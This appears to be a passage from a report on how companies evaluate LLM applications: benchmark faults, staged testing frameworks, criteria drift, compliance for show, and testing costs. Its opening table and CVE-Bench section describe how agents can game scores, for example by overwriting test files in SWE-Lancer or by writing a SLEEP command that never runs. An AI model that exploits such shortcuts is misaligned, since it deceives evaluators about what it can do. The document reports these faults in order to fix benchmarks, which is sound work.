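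| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Doing nothing counts as success on impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites have changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |
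| CVE-Bench | The scorer looks for an attack command without checking that it ran | 32.5 points too high |

The first two rows show how much an agent could gain from a fault, though an agent that attempts the tasks honestly may gain nothing. But the do-nothing agent beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%, so a score in that range is not evidence that an agent can handle airline bookings. The company could run the same check on its own test by scoring an assistant that refers every question to the personnel department. If 40% of the questions fall outside the approved documents, that assistant will score 40%.

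The other three rows concern real attempts. For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an earlier team had reported as correct. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked. The table's figure of 28 points is the most that repairing them could add, and only an agent that then solved all 13 would gain that much.

CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, gives the clearest comparison of scores before and after a repair. One attack makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The scorer searched the database log for the word SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing it anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. In another task, agents had to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could also pass by contacting the server directly. Closing that shortcut lowered success rates by a further 10%.

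These effects are large and go in both directions, so a company can't correct for them by taking a few points off every score. But they come from serious faults in tasks and scoring. Fixing a different fault, such as a missing replication script, might not change a score.

It is also hard to tell how much the checklist itself contributed to the improvements. Zhu and colleagues noticed the server shortcut because agents kept passing in trial runs, and a careful developer might have noticed this without a checklist. Other researchers have started to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to its own benchmark and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap. Reporting that gap is useful to readers, but it doesn't show that the checklist made the benchmark better.

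### Whether whole frameworks improve decisions

To find out whether a framework improves decisions, researchers would have to compare teams that use it with similar teams that don't. Liang describes such a study for acceptance-test-driven development but leaves it to future work. Teams of equal size would build the same application from the same documents, with the same models to choose from and the same amount of time. Some would write acceptance tests first, some would adjust prompts after informal inspection, and some would build the system and then run a fixed benchmark. The researchers would test each finished system on questions that no team had seen.

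No trial appears to have compared teams that use a whole framework with teams that don't, and such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 30% of teams normally release a system that misses its requirements, and a framework halves that to 15%. The trial would need about 120 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the accuracy of the finished systems would take fewer teams. If accuracy varies between teams with a standard deviation of five points, about 25 teams per group are enough to detect a four-point difference. But that comparison would test whether the framework produces better systems, not whether it stops managers from releasing bad ones.

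The user study that favoured CheckList compared practitioners with and without a method, but it covered only the writing of tests. TEL'M's demonstration, the parity study, compared models, not ways of testing them.

The largest field trial took place in Singapore. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how 17 organisations had specialist firms test their applications, which included a hospital's report summariser and an airport chatbot. Each pair chose the risks that mattered, then chose metrics, test data and a scoring method, and finally ran the tests. This process was staged, although it wasn't called that. The organisers chose not to seek access to the test results, so the report can't show how many serious faults the testers found or whether anyone changed a release decision. Almost all the applications were already in use, at least by a limited group.

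The programme has continued as a permanent "sandbox". AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, but gives no figures on faults or decisions either. The trade article *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a related framework that produced structured, evidence-based assessments in several case studies. That account comes from a report by the framework's supporters, and a well-structured assessment can still lead to a bad decision.

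Even accurate results may not help a team improve its system. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, most of whom rent a model, as our company does. Many had collected evaluation data but couldn't use it to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search component or the model. The researchers call this the results-actionability gap. A company that follows TEL'M fully could still measure its error rate precisely without learning what to fix.

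One of the Singapore tests suggests a remedy. Changi General Hospital's application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up care. At first, the test compared only the final output with an expert's version. The testing firm, Softserve, added checks on the facts the model extracted and on whether those facts led to the right recommendation under the medical guidelines. If a recommendation is wrong, the hospital can now see which step failed.

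*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in studying a framework as a whole. Its framework is for outside assessors, who interview everyone from executives to users, grade each stage of a system's development on a four-level scale, and write a report with recommendations. The researchers tried it on a private company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts to comment on it.

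According to the interviews, the company had built the tagging tool because its leaders wanted to show they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. The intended users had too little say in the plans, received the tool badly, and never got to use it in their daily work. Kim and colleagues argue that an assessment at the planning stage would have made this failure cheaper. That is plausible, but they examined the tool after the company had abandoned it, when the outcome was already known. They also collected no data on how well either system performed, so they tested only part of their method.

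They acknowledge these limits, make no causal claim, and write that a true test of effectiveness would be a randomized study over several years. They also cite an earlier review in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI lacked even suggestive evidence of being usable or effective.

For now, the case for adopting a whole framework depends on reasoning from its parts. Some faults distort scores badly, a staged process gives testers several chances to catch them, and managers with accurate scores should decide better. Each step is reasonable. Even so, a framework may not help if managers ignore the scores or the team spends its time on the wrong stage.

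### Criteria that emerge during testing

One objection to a fixed order is that people often don't know what they want until they see what the system produces. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) reports that developers rapidly revised their criteria as they graded a model's outputs, because grading helped them work out what mattered. The paper calls this criteria drift and compares it to teachers updating a marking scheme as they come across common mistakes. Van der Maden and colleagues similarly defend "vibe checks", in which developers try a few inputs and see how the answers feel, as a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems. People in both of Kim and colleagues' pilots also said that the stages of development overlap or repeat.

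Some of the drift in criteria may not be an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and lay users also added and refined criteria after reading outputs, but raises the question of whether they had discovered something general or were reacting to those particular outputs. Some of their earlier concerns became less prominent, perhaps because the outputs had narrowed their attention.

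Suppose a personnel officer accepts 93 of 100 answers. While reading them, she decides that a good answer must mention any deadline, which would disqualify nine of the 93. She also decides that an answer may cite a whole document instead of a section, which would admit five of the seven she rejected. Both changes are sensible, but if the company can choose which to adopt after seeing the results, it can report a score as low as 84% or as high as 98%.

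The team can let the criteria change while it works on its tuning questions, then fix them before anyone sees the answers to the evaluation questions. TEL'M allows for this, since Cybenko and colleagues call its strict sequence "aspirational". If the evaluation answers suggest another criterion, the company can report the planned score and apply the new criterion in the next evaluation. It should make an exception for serious harm, such as a privacy leak, which should block the release even if no one had planned to look for it.

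This answers most of the objection, but *Who Validates the Validators?* warns that developers may have to rethink their criteria whenever the outputs change, and a new model can make new kinds of mistakes. A company that updates its assistant every month will have to repeat the early stages more often than the numbered lists suggest.

### Completing the forms without testing the risk

Marks worries that organisations will complete an assessment without assessing the right risk, and the scoring in *BetterBench* shows how easily that could happen. All criteria count equally, so a benchmark that fully meets two-thirds of them and none of the rest averages 10 points, which counts as reasonably good. The unmet third could include statistical uncertainty. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that developers could game the score by meeting the easy criteria, but reply that the resulting benchmark would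 still be better than one that met none. This is true but doesn't help someone who trusts a benchmark because of its good score.

Standard metrics can cause the same problem. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of a colonoscopy report summary that omits the number of polyps. A summary with 19 of 20 facts scores 95% on a metric that weights all facts equally, although the missing fact may make it useless. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes running tests and computing numbers as "the easy part", and choosing the tests and interpreting the results as hard. A form can more easily record that someone ran a test than that the test was the right one.

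Marks proposes that managers ask what the evaluation was meant to find out, why the testers chose those measurements, what assumptions affected the results, and what nobody tested. Kim and colleagues, who also worry about organisations complying only for show, suggest studying whether regularly publishing assessment reports would make them more accountable. But organisations could treat either measure as a formality too.

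Deliberately breaking the system can test both a release gate and the whole process, and is harder to fake than a form. If a version that applies the salaried policy to warehouse workers passes, the process doesn't test for that mistake, even if the paperwork is complete. The company can plant only faults it has thought of, so it still needs to talk to the warehouse workers.

### What small evaluators can afford

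Many tests in the Singapore pilot took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds. Thirteen of the 17 organisations had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Testers also needed more of experts' time than people tend to expect. Reuel and colleagues admit that some of their criteria, such as involving domain experts, could keep researchers with less money and fewer connections from building benchmarks.

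Rare failures take even more testing to find. To be 99.99% confident of catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of cases, a tester needs about 92,000 random prompts per type of risk. A contributor to the AI Verify Foundation's report gives a figure of about 10,000, but that many random prompts would reveal such a failure only about 63% of the time.

Liang replies that organisations should compare the cost of testing with the cost of incidents, audit failures and repeated manual checks. The result depends on how heavily the system is used. Suppose 100 hours of testing lead to changes that raise the policy assistant's accuracy by one percentage point, and each wrong answer takes half an hour to correct. A company with 5,000 questions a month would avoid 50 wrong answers and save 25 hours each month, so it would recover the testing time in four months, while a small firm with 50 questions a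 month would need about 33 years.

The small firm can't shrink the test in proportion to its size, because the required sample depends mainly on how precise a claim it wants to make. In the earlier power calculation, showing that an assistant with a true accuracy of 93% meets a 90% requirement took 716 questions. Grading them at ten minutes each takes about 119 hours for a firm of any size.

The small firm can run fewer tests and claim less about its assistant. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a post from a UK government digital office, describes a modular approach in which teams choose tests based on the type of system, its use and the level of risk. The firm might check that the assistant can't open other people's records, read 30 answers by hand, and tell employees to confirm anything important with a person. These checks wouldn't support a claim of 90% accuracy,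 but the firm might not need to make one. Kim and colleagues suggest that organisations with little money assess a project while it is still a plan, when dropping a bad idea costs least.

Someone still has to decide which tests to leave out, and a small firm is unlikely to employ anyone who has done that before. Singapore announced a scheme in May 2026 to accredit outside testers, which should make competent testers easier to find, though not necessarily cheaper. A supplier that sells the same assistant to hundreds of small firms could spread the cost of shared tests, such as those for privacy and citations, across all of them. Each firm would then have to test only how the assistant handles the firm's own leave rules.
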